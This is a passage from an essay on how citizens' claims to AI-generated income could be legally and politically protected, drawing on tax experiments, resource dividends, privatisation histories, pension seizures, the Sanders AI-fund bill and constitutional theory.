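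They considered Ghana and Mauritania good candidates because both had recently found oil, but they warned against trying the plan in countries with extremely weak governments. This is a serious limitation, since those countries have the most to gain from the plan.

### Whether taxpayers demand more

Experiments can separate the effect of taxes from other differences between countries. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) worked with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas, in the months before a local election. One group paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's revenue came from taxes. The other paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls, meaning oil, gas and transfers from the national government. Everyone could then send a postcard about the district government.

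People in the tax group were about 5 percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and 6 points more likely to use the postcard to express dissatisfaction, but they were no more likely to send one.

Paler also gave some participants figures on the government's actual spending. The figures led to a 44-percentage-point increase in the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed, and prompted at least as much action in the windfall group as among taxpayers. A government that published clear accounts might therefore achieve much of what Devarajan and colleagues want from a tax. Other researchers who reran Paler's analysis reproduced seven of eight claims, according to the entry on *Keeping the Public Purse* in FORRT's database of repeated studies.

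The most useful test for a public share in AI comes from Uganda. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports a game played for real money, with 1,032 people in the role of citizens. In each round, a leader received a fund of 10 units and decided how much to give to a citizen, who had already named the lowest amount they would accept. If the leader gave less, the citizen paid 1 unit to make the leader lose 4.

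In the tax version, citizens received a wage of 10 units and paid 5 in tax, which the researchers doubled to create the fund. In the windfall versions, citizens received 5 units, and the fund came from oil, foreign aid or an unexplained grant. Citizens therefore had the same amount of money in all these versions when the leader made the decision. In other versions, the researchers told citizens that 5 of the 10 units of oil or aid money were their share, though the citizens never held that money.

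| What the researchers changed | Rise in the lowest amount citizens would accept |
|---|---|
| Citizens paid a tax | 0.42 units |
| Citizens heard that half the oil money was their share | 0.44 units |
| Citizens heard that half the aid money was their share | 0.40 units |
| Citizens heard that oil money belongs to all Ugandans | no significant change |

These effects are modest, since citizens on average demanded between 4 and 5.5 units. But telling people they had a definite personal share worked as well as taxing them, while telling them the money belonged to everyone had no effect. This suggests that a state fund that belongs to "the people" will have fewer defenders than one that sends each citizen a statement of a personal share. It is less certain that a feeling of ownership explains the result, because the message about oil did not clearly make people feel more strongly that the money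 was theirs. The researchers attribute this to a cruder question in that part of the study.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether taxes make people demand more of their leaders. In similar games in Uganda, Martin found that taxing people's earnings made them 12 percent more willing to punish leaders, and 30 percent more in the group with the most experience of paying tax. Martin's explanation is that people resent a loss more than a missed gain. But *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, by de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, found in large surveys of Ghanaians and Ugandans that people were just as demanding about oil and aid money as about taxes. One possible reason is that many taxes in these countries are hidden in prices. In Peruvian mining districts, Alvarado (2024) found it easier to strengthen people's sense of ownership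 over taxes than over mining income, though many people there were barely aware of the taxes they paid.

Taxes that people notice probably make them somewhat more demanding of their government, but the effect seems too small and unreliable to justify the Nigerian plan on its own.

### Iran and Guyana

Iran has run the largest trial of regular payments to almost everyone. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the very low prices of petrol, gas, electricity and bread. To compensate, it began paying 455,000 rials a month for each person, or about $45 at the official exchange rate. More than 70 million people received the money, which came to about 29 percent of median household income. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no sign that the payments led people to work less overall.

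The government fixed the payment in rials and did not raise it with prices. Inflation was about 21 percent in the first full Iranian year, 31 percent in the second and 35 percent in the third. Prices rose to about 2.1 times their starting level over those three years, so the payment had lost more than half its value by early 2014. By early 2022 it bought less than a tenth of what it had at the start and was worth under $2 at the market exchange rate. The payments contributed to the inflation, because they cost more than the higher energy prices brought in and the government covered some of the gap with money from the central bank. International sanctions and the collapse of the currency made inflation much worse.

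Openly taking the money away was harder. In 2014 the government asked better-off Iranians to give up their payments, but about 73 million people applied to keep them and only about 2.4 million declined them. The government never had to cancel the original payment for everyone, because inflation removed most of its value without a vote or an announcement. In 2022 it introduced new payments of 3 or 4 million rials a month, which left out the richest tenth of the population.

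Inflation is a very easy way for a ruler to take back a public claim. The Nigerian proposal protects well against it because citizens would own a share of the oil income instead of a fixed sum. If prices and oil income both doubled, the payment would double too. A law that promised every citizen $1,000 a year from AI would lack this protection, and even 3 percent inflation would reduce the payment's value by about a quarter in ten years.

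Guyana, which began producing oil in December 2019, has made occasional grants instead. In October 2024 President Irfaan Ali announced a one-time payment of 100,000 Guyanese dollars, about $480, to every adult citizen. He had first planned a payment to each household. In 2025 the government added a grant of the same size for newborns. It also cut income tax that year, the opposite of what Moss and Devarajan recommended.

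Ali won re-election in September 2025. The grants fit Gillies' prediction that leaders will share oil money when they need the majority's votes. But no Guyanese citizen has a right to another grant, so a later government that didn't need those votes could stop paying them without breaking any promise.

### When people have no other income

The case for taxing the payment back rests on three effects. A tax makes the government depend on people's cooperation, shows them how much money the government has, and makes them feel that public money is theirs. If AI replaced most paid work and people lived on their share of AI income, the tax would no longer make the government depend on their cooperation.

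In this invented example, the tax rate is 30 percent.

| Per person | Wages and AI payment | AI payment only |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $40,000 | $0 |
| AI payment | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tax | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| Tax lost if people earn or report a quarter less in wages | $3,000 | $0 |

People who earn wages can reduce the government's revenue by working less, hiding income or going on strike. People who live on the payment cannot, because the government can deduct the $3,000 tax before it pays them. They would receive $7,000, the same as if the government had kept $3,000 and paid the rest as an untaxed grant. Taxing the payment therefore would not increase what a ruler would lose by cancelling it.

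The other two effects could remain. If a yearly statement showed that each citizen's share was $10,000 and that the government had kept $3,000, people would know what they were owed, and the Ugandan results suggest that they would care. The government could send such a statement without moving the money back and forth. But people would have less to spend on watching the government once their wages were gone, and in the model of Devarajan and colleagues this alone reduces scrutiny.

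Citizens who care about the money also need the power to protect it. In the Ugandan game, every citizen could pay 1 unit to take 4 from a bad leader, because the researchers enforced the rule. Outside the laboratory, citizens need elections, courts, strikes or the threat of revolt to punish a bad leader, and automation could weaken all of these.

The timing is also less favourable for AI income than for oil. *Taxation, Accountability, and Cash Transfers*, by Devarajan and Do, argues that a government whose oil is running out may have to give citizens control of the remaining income. It will soon need their taxes, and handing over the money is a believable way to show that it will answer to them. A government that expects AI income to grow will need its citizens' taxes less each year, so its reason to make such a commitment will weaken.

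## Putting the shares in citizens' own names

Alaskans receive a dividend only if their legislators vote each year to pay it. Under universal basic capital, citizens would own the shares themselves, and companies would send them dividends as they do to other shareholders. The payments would continue if the government did nothing. To stop them, it would have to take property from millions of named people and make banks and brokers change their records.

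A 22 percent public stake in AI companies might pay each American $450 a year, from about $9,000 of shares. A government could still take the income without taking the shares, for example through a special tax on dividends from citizens' accounts. The shares are safer if the law treats them like everyone else's, because any measure against them then also hurts private investors.

A government could instead give people cash and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho suggest that many would save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trust the state to look after them. Their second reason for giving people shares is that widespread ownership may also protect people other than the owners, since a few people who controlled most automated capital could gain too much political influence. Their third reason, that the state can manage capital more cheaply in bulk, supports a state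 fund at least as much as individual shares.

### Accounts for American children

The United States already gives some children a small amount of capital. A 2025 tax law created Trump Accounts, which opened on July 4, 2026. The federal government puts $1,000 into the account of each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028, according to The 19th's *What are Trump Accounts for kids?* (2026). The money goes into low-fee funds that track American shares, and families generally can't withdraw it before the year the child turns 18. If the $1,000 grew by 5 percent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 by then and could pay $120 a year.

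In October the Treasury finished opening accounts automatically for over 60 million more children. A parent must still claim an account before the child can receive the $1,000, according to *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026). Most of these children were born too early to qualify, so their accounts will stay empty unless relatives, employers or donors pay in.

Britain's experience suggests that a later government is much more likely to stop giving shares to new people than to take them from people who already own them. In 2005 the government introduced Child Trust Funds for children born from September 2002 onwards. About 6 million children got one, usually with £250 in it. A new government stopped the payments for later babies in 2010 and 2011 to reduce the deficit, but it left the existing accounts alone.

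Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance defends giving people shares instead of cash. He argues that redistribution makes poor people subservient to the rich, whereas "pre-distribution" gives them "a seat at the bargaining table". A child with an index fund doesn't get such a seat, because the fund's manager votes the shares.

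Private gifts of shares have started too. MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares As ‘Universal Basic Income’* (2026) describes Musk's gift as a step towards universal basic capital, which now has some support in both parties. Diamandis's *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI* (2026) estimates that this gift and a planned Anthropic fund holding 5 percent of the company's shares are together worth about two days of American pay.

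### How owners could vote to protect their shares

British Conservative governments sold many state companies in the 1980s and early 1990s, often far too cheaply. Gratton-Lavoie's *Privatization, Diffusion of Share Ownership, and Politics* lists a gap of 33 percent between British Telecom's offer price in 1984 and its market price a day later. For ten of the twelve regional electricity companies sold in 1990, the gap was between 42 and 66 percent.

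*Machiavellian Privatization* (Biais and Perotti, 2002) explains why a government might do this deliberately. In the model, a right-wing government faces an opposition that wants more redistribution, and voters in the middle initially agree with the opposition. If these voters buy enough shares, they change sides, because redistribution would now reduce the value of what they own. The government usually can't legally reserve shares for them, so it charges a low price and rations the shares. The more unequal the society, the lower the price has to be, and in extreme cases the government gives the shares away.

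Free shares also solve a problem of expectations, as Biais and Perotti pointed out in an earlier version of their paper. If investors think few middle-class people will buy, they expect the opposition to win and the shares to lose value. So they don't buy, and the opposition does win. This can't happen if everyone already has shares.

In a simple invented example, a country has 100 people, and its AI companies pay $1 million a year in dividends. A party proposes to seize all the shares and divide the income equally. Managers would leave and investment would fall, which would reduce the income by a fifth, so each person would get $8,000 a year. Everyone votes for whatever pays them more.

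| Who owns the shares | Dividend of a typical new owner | Votes for seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rich people own everything | none | 90 |
| Everyone shares 50% equally, the rich own the rest | $5,000 | 90 |
| Everyone shares 85% equally, the rich own the rest | $8,500 | 0 |
| 41 middle-income people share 35%, the rich own the rest | about $8,540 | 49 |

In the second row, citizens still vote for seizure because they would gain $3,000 each. Equal ownership changes the result only if the public owns more than 80 percent of the shares, because 80 percent of the income would survive a seizure. If only half the income would survive, just over half the shares would be enough. The theory is Machiavellian because, as the last row shows, the government needs to give away only 35 percent of the shares if it gives them to 41 people who form a majority with the rich. The poorest 49 get nothing.

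The table shows when a majority would take shares from the rich. Citizens' own shares are easier to defend in a vote. Suppose all 100 people own equal shares of half the companies, and a party proposes to give that half to 30 of its supporters. The other 70 would each lose $5,000 a year and would vote against it.

Schmidt (2000), in *The political economy of mass privatization and the risk of expropriation*, considered the danger that later governments in Eastern Europe might take money from successful private firms to subsidise failing ones. Schmidt's model predicts less expropriation if the state has given the population more free shares. It also matters which shares people get. In another invented example, ten firms have ten workers each. Four firms make a profit of $200,000 and six make nothing. A party proposes to take half the profits and give them to the owners of the failing firms,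 but a quarter of this money is lost on the way.

If workers own the firms they work for, 60 people gain $5,000 each and 40 lose $10,000 each, so the plan passes. If everyone owns an equal share of all ten firms, everyone's income falls from $8,000 to $7,000 and nobody supports the plan. This is why Schmidt prefers equal shares in many firms to shares for insiders. Schmidt also finds that giving away some shares can raise the government's revenue from selling the rest, because investors have less to fear.

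Schmidt would discourage people from selling their shares for cash. If 51 people in the third row of the table sold theirs to the rich, they would each gain $8,000 a year from a seizure and could vote it through.

In all these models, a majority of votes decides what happens. Gratton-Lavoie also assumes that a party keeps its election promises because breaking them would do it too much harm, but a powerful ruler might not have to worry about that. If the ruler in the example can ignore elections, the 70 losers matter only if they can strike, revolt or cause other trouble. Biais and Perotti's strategy can also fail in a democracy if inequality is extreme or if insiders demand too many of the shares, and both are real possibilities with AI companies.

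### Whether shares change people's politics

*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018) reports an experiment run before Israel's March 2015 election. The researchers randomly assigned 1,036 Jewish Israeli voters to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, or vouchers to buy assets. Another 309 formed a control group. The assets were worth about $50 or $100. Each week, people could trade up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. The political questions came in separate surveys, and when the researchers asked what the study was about, only one person mentioned the election.

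In the control group, 36 percent voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks, and 25 percent voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart them. Receiving assets lowered the right's vote share by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the left's by 4 to 6 points. Some of the change in voting intentions remained a year later.

This supports the idea that owning shares changes votes, but not Biais and Perotti's explanation of why. Peace talks tend to raise share prices, so people who still held assets on election day had a financial reason to vote for the left. But the effect was at least as strong among people who no longer held them. Jha and Shayo think following the market made people more aware of what conflict costs the economy. Shares in an account nobody looks at might therefore have little effect on votes.

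In Finland, local telephone companies that belonged to their customers became listed companies, so tens of thousands of people acquired shares without having decided to invest. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) compared voting in the areas where this happened with voting elsewhere. In the published version, the vote for right-of-centre parties rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points after the conversions. The researchers also looked at conversions in which the shares did not become publicly listed, and concluded that wealth and taxes could not fully explain the change. They studied areas rather than individuals, so they could not see which people changed their vote.

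These effects are large enough to decide a close election, but far too small to unite a population against a government. Owning shares may also reduce support for redistribution. *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021) reports an experiment in which people who invested became more right-wing on equality and on whether people deserve what they have. Citizens with a few AI shares might defend them but also vote against higher taxes on much larger fortunes.

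### How Russians and Czechs lost their vouchers

From 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers, each with a face value of 10,000 roubles, that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people had never owned a share and needed money because prices were rising very fast, so they sold their vouchers cheaply. Managers and workers could also buy a majority of the shares in their own company on favourable terms, and most companies chose this option. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny argued in 1993 that political considerations largely determined the design of such programmes. Insiders could have blocked privatisation in Russia, so the reformers gave them a large share of the companies.

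Managers and officials often acquired valuable assets at a fraction of their market price, according to *Opportunistic privatization* (2023). The worst sales came after the voucher programme. In 1995 the government borrowed from banks, using shares in oil and metal companies as security. When it did not repay the loans, the banks auctioned the shares, usually to themselves or their associates, and ordinary Russians had no part in the sales.

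Czechs lost money in a different way. For about 1,000 crowns, an adult could buy a book of points and bid for shares, but most people gave their points to investment funds. The best-known group, Viktor Kožený's Harvard funds, promised to pay back ten times the cost after a year and attracted about 800,000 people. The managers of many funds and companies then sold assets cheaply to businesses they secretly owned, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. Citizens kept their shares, but these were worth much less. A ban on selling shares might have helped some Russians, but it would not have stopped Czech managers from stripping the companies' assets.

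The new owners of Russian companies did not demand good courts to protect their property, as many reformers had expected. *After the Big Bang* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2004) explains why. Someone who plans to strip a company and move the money abroad is better off with weak courts. Owners who expect enough others to do this also expect the law to stay weak, which gives them more reason to strip assets too.

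Americans would face less danger of this kind if they owned a broad index of listed shares than if each owned a small piece of a private AI lab. The price of listed shares is public, and large investors watch the managers. A private lab's founders could move profits into another company, and few citizens would be able to tell.

### Coal shares in Mongolia

In 2011 Mongolia began giving its citizens shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company that owns part of one of the world's largest coal deposits. Each person was eventually supposed to have 1,072 shares, which would give citizens about 20 percent of the company in total. The state kept the rest. The government planned to list the company on foreign stock exchanges, which would have given the shares a market price, but it repeatedly postponed the listing.

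Politicians treated the company as a source of cash. It borrowed against future coal deliveries to a Chinese buyer, and the government spent some of the money on handouts. Before the 2012 election, some citizens could exchange part of their shares for cash. Around 2020, people with the full 1,072 shares received a dividend of about 96,000 tugriks, or roughly $34. In December 2022, thousands protested in the capital over claims that officials and businesspeople had stolen huge amounts of coal.

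Mongolians owned the shares in their own names, but a minister could still block the dividend because the state controlled the company. Shares in companies that the government doesn't run would avoid this problem, though it could return if a state fund owned another large block of the same companies.

### Pension accounts in Argentina and Hungary

Argentina and Hungary show that a democratic government can quickly take assets from millions of named people. Argentina had let workers save for retirement in private accounts since 1994, and by 2008 more than 9 million people had accounts, worth roughly $25 billion in total. On October 21, 2008, during the financial crisis, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed moving all the accounts into the state pension system. The stock market fell by about a tenth that day. The government said it was protecting pensioners from the crash, but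 it also had large debts to pay. The Senate approved the plan a month later, and Fernández won re-election easily in 2011.

Hungary's government put pressure on each account holder instead. About 3 million people had private pension accounts, together worth around a tenth of the country's yearly output. In late 2010 the government diverted new contributions to its own budget. It then announced that people could keep their accounts only if they said so in person by the end of January 2011, and that those who did would earn no further state pension. About 97 percent let the government take the money. The average account held only around $5,000, so keeping it was a bad choice for anyone who expected to lose a much more valuable pension. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party won again in 2014.

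Both governments made it easier to take back people's property by giving them a promise in exchange. A future government could do the same with AI shares. Suppose each citizen's $9,000 of shares pays $450 a year, and the government offers $600 a year for life to anyone who gives them up. Many people would probably accept. If a later government stopped paying after five years, those people would have received $3,000 for their $9,000 of shares and would have no shares left to sell or defend.

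The accounts were also easy to take because most people were not yet receiving income from them. A 35-year-old worker lost money due 30 years later, which the state promised to replace. Shares that pay a dividend every year should be harder to take, since people would notice the first missing payment. Trump Accounts are more like the pension accounts, because a child gets nothing from them for 18 years. Constitutional protection of property might also have made the takeovers harder, but it would have to cover transfers that people had technically accepted.

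### Whether people should be able to sell

If people can sell their shares, those who most need the income may be the first to lose it. If 5 percent of the remaining owners sold all their shares each year, more than half of the original owners would have none after 14 years. The remaining owners would be fewer and richer, and a government could win votes by taking from them.

The longest-running American experiment with shares that people can't sell began in 1971, when Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples with 44 million acres and $962.5 million. Most of this went to new corporations that Native people would own. Nearly 80,000 people enrolled, and each generally received 100 shares in a regional corporation. For 20 years, they could not sell the shares or use them as loan collateral.

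As 1991 approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the companies and get the land too. So in 1988 Congress changed the law to continue the ban on selling shares unless holders of a majority of a corporation's voting shares vote to end it. None of the regional corporations appears to have ended it. More than 50 years after the shares were issued, Native shareholders and their heirs still own the companies, whereas many Russians sold their vouchers within months.

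The ban on selling shares also has disadvantages. Shareholders can't move their money out of a badly run company, and without a market they can't see trouble in a falling share price. Several corporations lost a lot of money in their early years, and the one for the Bering Straits region went bankrupt in 1986. Some have since paid much larger dividends than others, so people's income depends partly on where their family enrolled. A ban on sales also doesn't stop people from killing owners to inherit their shares, as happened to Osage owners of oil shares in Oklahoma in the 1920s.

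People born after December 18, 1971, received no shares of their own. They could inherit some, or wait for existing shareholders to vote to issue more. Shareholders of several corporations have done so, although it dilutes their own holdings. A national scheme that gave out shares only once would also leave out people born later, and Trump Accounts already favour children born in four particular years.

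A ban on selling shares for cash would be less harmful if people could switch between several broad funds. They could leave a bad manager without losing their stake and would not depend on one company's success. They should receive dividends in cash but not be able to borrow against future ones, because otherwise a lender could end up with most of the income.

Inheritance would still make ownership unequal over time. If two parents have 100 shares each, an only child inherits 200, while each of four children inherits 50. The state could instead collect the shares of people who die and give them to newborns, which would keep ownership equal. But a government could later keep the shares it collected. Slightly less than 1 percent of Americans die each year, so after 30 years it would own about a quarter of all citizens' shares without taking any from a living person.

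## Writing the legal protection

Some kinds of law make it harder than others for a government to stop a dividend or keep the shares of people who die. The table compares four kinds in the United States, from the weakest protection to the strongest.

| Legal form | What the government must do to end the payment | What it owes citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Pass another law, or do nothing if the payment needs a yearly vote | Nothing |
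| Trust fund created by law | The same, though more people may notice | Nothing |
| Shares that citizens own | Pass a law and pay for the shares | Full market value |
| Constitutional clause | Win two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states | Whatever the new amendment provides |

A federal trust fund is less secure than its name suggests, because Congress writes its terms and can change them. A private trustee has to follow terms that someone else wrote.

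Adding a clause to the Constitution is as hard as removing one, since 13 states could block either change. Congress can more easily give people shares by an ordinary law, and the Constitution then protects those shares like any other property.

Constitutions are easier to change in some countries than in others. The Hungarian party that took over most private pension accounts had more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and in 2011 it used its own votes to replace the whole constitution.

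### Why Congress can cut a benefit

Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913, paid Social Security taxes for almost 20 years and qualified for an old-age pension in 1955. The next year the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. A 1954 law ended the pensions of people deported on such grounds, so Nestor lost his, which was $55.60 a month according to the Cato Institute.

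A lower court held that Nestor had a property right to his Social Security benefits, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). The Court reasoned that the tax is not like the premium on a private annuity, because a worker's benefits depend on past earnings rather than on the amount of tax paid. It added that Congress needed to adapt the system to unpredictable economic conditions, and that the original law had expressly let Congress "alter, amend, or repeal" any part.

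The Constitution still forbids arbitrary cuts, but only those "utterly lacking in rational justification". The Court upheld this cut because a pensioner who lives abroad does not spend the money in America, and it did not matter whether Congress had considered that reason.

An AI dividend under an ordinary law would be at least as easy to cut as Social Security, because citizens would have paid nothing towards it. A government could start by cutting off people whom few others would defend, as Congress did with deported Communists. A trust fund would add little protection, since Social Security already had one when Nestor lost his pension.

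The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. If Congress took back $9,000 of shares from each of 343 million people, it would owe them about $3.1 trillion. Congress would therefore have little reason to take the shares, and citizens would still have their value if it did. The pension takeovers in Argentina and Hungary suggest that the law should require payment in cash, so that a government can't offer another promise instead. However, the compensation rule generally doesn't prevent Congress from taxing the dividends.

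### How one Congress can bind the next

A law declaring that no later Congress may cancel the dividend would not protect it, because a later Congress could repeal that law too. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, traces the problem to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that a ruler who can repeal a law is not bound by it.

Congress can bind its successors mainly by giving people property or making contracts with them. During the First World War, the government sold soldiers insurance against death and disability, and in 1933 Congress tried to cancel some of the policies to save money. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not do this because the policies were contracts. The Court added that Congress could withdraw veterans' pensions because they were gifts.

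Even a signed agreement can fail to protect a benefit if the law behind it lets Congress change the terms. Some states had brought their employees into Social Security under agreements that allowed the states to withdraw later. In 1983 Congress ended that option, and California sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress had taken no property, because it had always reserved the right to amend the law. A law meant to make an AI share count as property should therefore leave out such a reservation, and preferably state that Congress gives up this power.

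### The payout in the Sanders bill

Under the U.S. Senate bill, 5 percent of the fund's average value, minus running costs, is "authorized to be appropriated" each year. This wording permits the spending but does not guarantee anyone a dividend, because Congress would still have to appropriate the money, as Alaska's legislature must for the state's dividend under the Wielechowski ruling.

Requiring a yearly vote makes the dividend much less secure. Suppose that in a given year the House, the Senate and the president each have an 80 percent chance of supporting the dividend, independently of one another. If all three must approve the payment, the chance that it is made is 51 percent. If the dividend is paid automatically unless all three agree to stop it, the chance is over 99 percent. In reality their choices are not independent, especially when one party controls all three, but an automatic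 payment would still be much safer.

The bill protects funding for the commission that runs the fund better than it protects the citizens' dividend. The commission's costs "shall be paid" from the fund, so they probably wouldn't need a yearly vote. The drafters could have used the same words for the dividend.

The maximum payout would also be unstable. It depends on the average of the fund's month-end values in the same fiscal year, so nobody would know the exact maximum until the year was over. If a $7 trillion fund lost 30 percent of its value just before a new fiscal year, the maximum would drop at once from $350 billion to $245 billion. With Alaska's five-year average, it would drop only to $329 billion.

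The Treasury secretary would estimate the value of any company that has no market price. If the secretary valued a company at $600 billion instead of $900 billion, the yearly maximum would be $7.5 billion lower. The secretary works for the president, so a president who wanted smaller payments might not have to ask Congress.

Congress also cannot pay out cash that the fund doesn't have. If companies kept all their profits to build data centres, the commission would have to sell shares or citizens would receive nothing. Selling 5 percent of its shares each year would reduce a 50 percent stake to about 30 percent after ten years, no matter how fast the share price rose.

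The bill bars any payout that would require selling shares. This protects citizens' future income, but may mean they are paid nothing now. The commission could still choose to sell, and the bill sets no minimum price and requires no auction. Commissioners loyal to a president could sell shares cheaply to the president's friends, much as Russian officials did in the 1990s. A cheap sale might breach the commission's duty to keep the fund solvent, but the bill gives citizens no right to sue over a breach.

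### Whether the president could fire the commissioners

The bill is meant to make the commission independent by letting the president remove any of the seven commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same wording protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, until June 29, 2026, eleven days after Sanders announced the bill.

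President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, saying that keeping them would not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire the officials who use it. The FTC uses that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress limit the president's power to fire FTC members.

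Presidents can now probably fire the members of dozens of similar bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four on the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

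Supporters of the Sanders bill could argue that the commission would differ from the FTC. It would mainly hold and vote shares, while the Treasury collected the tax and the FTC made companies separate their AI businesses. The Court also accepted that some organisations created by Congress, such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, have no executive power.

This argument would probably fail. The commission would be part of the Treasury and would use public property to pursue aims Congress had chosen, such as worker welfare and public safety. The closest early precedent, the Sinking Fund Commission, also weakens the argument. Congress created it in 1790 to buy back government debt, and Roberts concluded that the president could remove its members at will.

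If the commission lost its protection, the rest of the law would probably remain in force, because in similar cases the Court has usually struck out only the invalid clause. The president would then control a body that voted half the shares of every large American AI company. Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both houses to take that power back, because the president could veto the attempt. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this problem about existing agencies in a separate opinion.

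The bill's other limits on appointments are fairly weak. No more than four commissioners may belong to one party, but a president could fire the other three and leave their seats empty. The president would choose four commissioners from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. For five of the seven seats, those leaders would have to consult the minority party's senior member on a committee, but they could reject that member's advice. All seven terms last five years, and the bill does not stagger them, so a president who took office as they ended could replace the whole commission without firing anyone.

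Congress could still restrict how the commission makes decisions, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. If five of the seven commissioners had to approve a sale of shares, at least one approving vote would have to come from outside the largest party. The president could not get around this by firing opponents, because the remaining four could not approve a sale. But the commission might be unable to act when it needed to. That would matter less for citizens if their payments did not depend on the commission's decisions.

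Some of the bill's remaining protections are better. The commission would publish all its shareholder votes at least once a quarter. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, and would have to wait five years after leaving before working for one. The commission could not use the fund to rescue a failing company. These rules would make corruption harder to hide, but they would not stop Congress from withholding the dividend.

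### What a stronger clause would provide

A stronger law might include these terms:

> Every citizen owns one equal unit of the fund as private property and may not sell it. On July 1 each year, the Treasury shall pay every citizen an equal part of the cash the fund received in the previous year. This law appropriates that money for this year and all later years. The commission may sell shares only at a public auction, and only if five commissioners agree. The proceeds stay in the fund to buy other shares. Congress may tax the yearly payments only as it taxes other dividends. Congress gives up the power to cancel or reduce a unit unless it first pays the owner the unit's full market value in cash. Any citizen who does not receive a payment may sue the United States for twice the amount.

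The payment would continue if Congress did nothing, and cancelling it would require both a new law and compensation. Citizens would receive no fixed percentage, so the government would never owe them cash that the companies had not paid out. Sale proceeds would stay in the fund so that a commission could not raise payments before an election by selling shares. Citizens would have a right to sue similar to the one in the Nigerian proposal. A citizen who won would usually get the money without a vote in Congress, because the Treasury pays most court judgments against the government from a permanent appropriation.

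The Supreme Court might not treat the units as property just because Congress called them property. Shares registered directly in citizens' names would be safer, since courts already know how to protect them. Congress could also try to take away the right to sue. The clause would make an open cancellation slow and expensive, but only if the government obeyed the courts.

### How long constitutions last

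A constitutional clause may not last, because most constitutions don't. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) estimated that the typical national constitution since 1789 has lasted 19 years. If half of all constitutions end within 19 years, the risk of one ending is about 3.6 percent a year. At that rate, a clause adopted when someone was 20 would have only about an 11 percent chance of lasting until that person was 80.

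This is a rough guide, because the risk varies widely between countries. The American constitution has been in force since 1789 and Norway's since 1814, whereas many Latin American countries have replaced theirs repeatedly. A new constitution may also keep a popular clause from the old one, but a government can ignore a clause while the constitution remains in force.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are detailed, involve many groups and are fairly easy to amend. The last finding is a problem for anyone who wants to make an AI dividend untouchable, because a government that can't amend a clause that has become very expensive may have more reason to replace the whole constitution. That risk should be lower if the clause entitles citizens to a share of actual income rather than a fixed sum.

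### Why rulers obey written rules

James Madison, one of the main designers of the American constitution, worried that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. Courts don't fully solve this problem, because judges depend on other people to carry out their rulings. But governments often obey rules they dislike, and several theories try to explain why.

North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) compares England before and after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and often failed to repay it on time. After the revolution, judges became more independent, and the king needed Parliament's cooperation to raise money. He also needed its consent to cheat lenders, and many wealthy people sat in Parliament. Lenders trusted the government much more, and its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688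 to almost £17 million in 1697.

Parliament could still break promises, so this arrangement mainly protected the people Parliament wanted to protect. It also worked because the king was fighting an expensive war that lenders could refuse to fund. To protect an AI dividend in the same way, citizens would need real influence over the legislature and control over something the government could not easily do without.

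*The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) argues that England's 1688 revolution succeeded because capitalist farming had created an elite that did not depend on favours from the state, and it disputes the importance of well-designed institutions. If that is right, people who live mainly on a state payment are badly placed to defend it, however well the law is drafted.

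*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) offers a theory that does not rely on lenders. A ruler can break the rules if citizens fail to resist together, and may be able to divide them by sharing the gains with some of them. Suppose a ruler needs the support of either the north or the south, and each region receives $100 billion a year from AI. The ruler cancels the south's payment, gives $30 billion of it to the north and keeps the rest. Resistance costs each region $10 billion and works only if both resist.

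If the north stays quiet, it gets $130 billion this year but may get nothing next year if the ruler turns on it. If both regions resist, the north has $90 billion this year and $100 billion next year. Resisting could therefore leave it with $190 billion over two years instead of $130 billion, but only if the south resists too. If the south doesn't, the north gives up the extra money and spends $10 billion for nothing. Each region's decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

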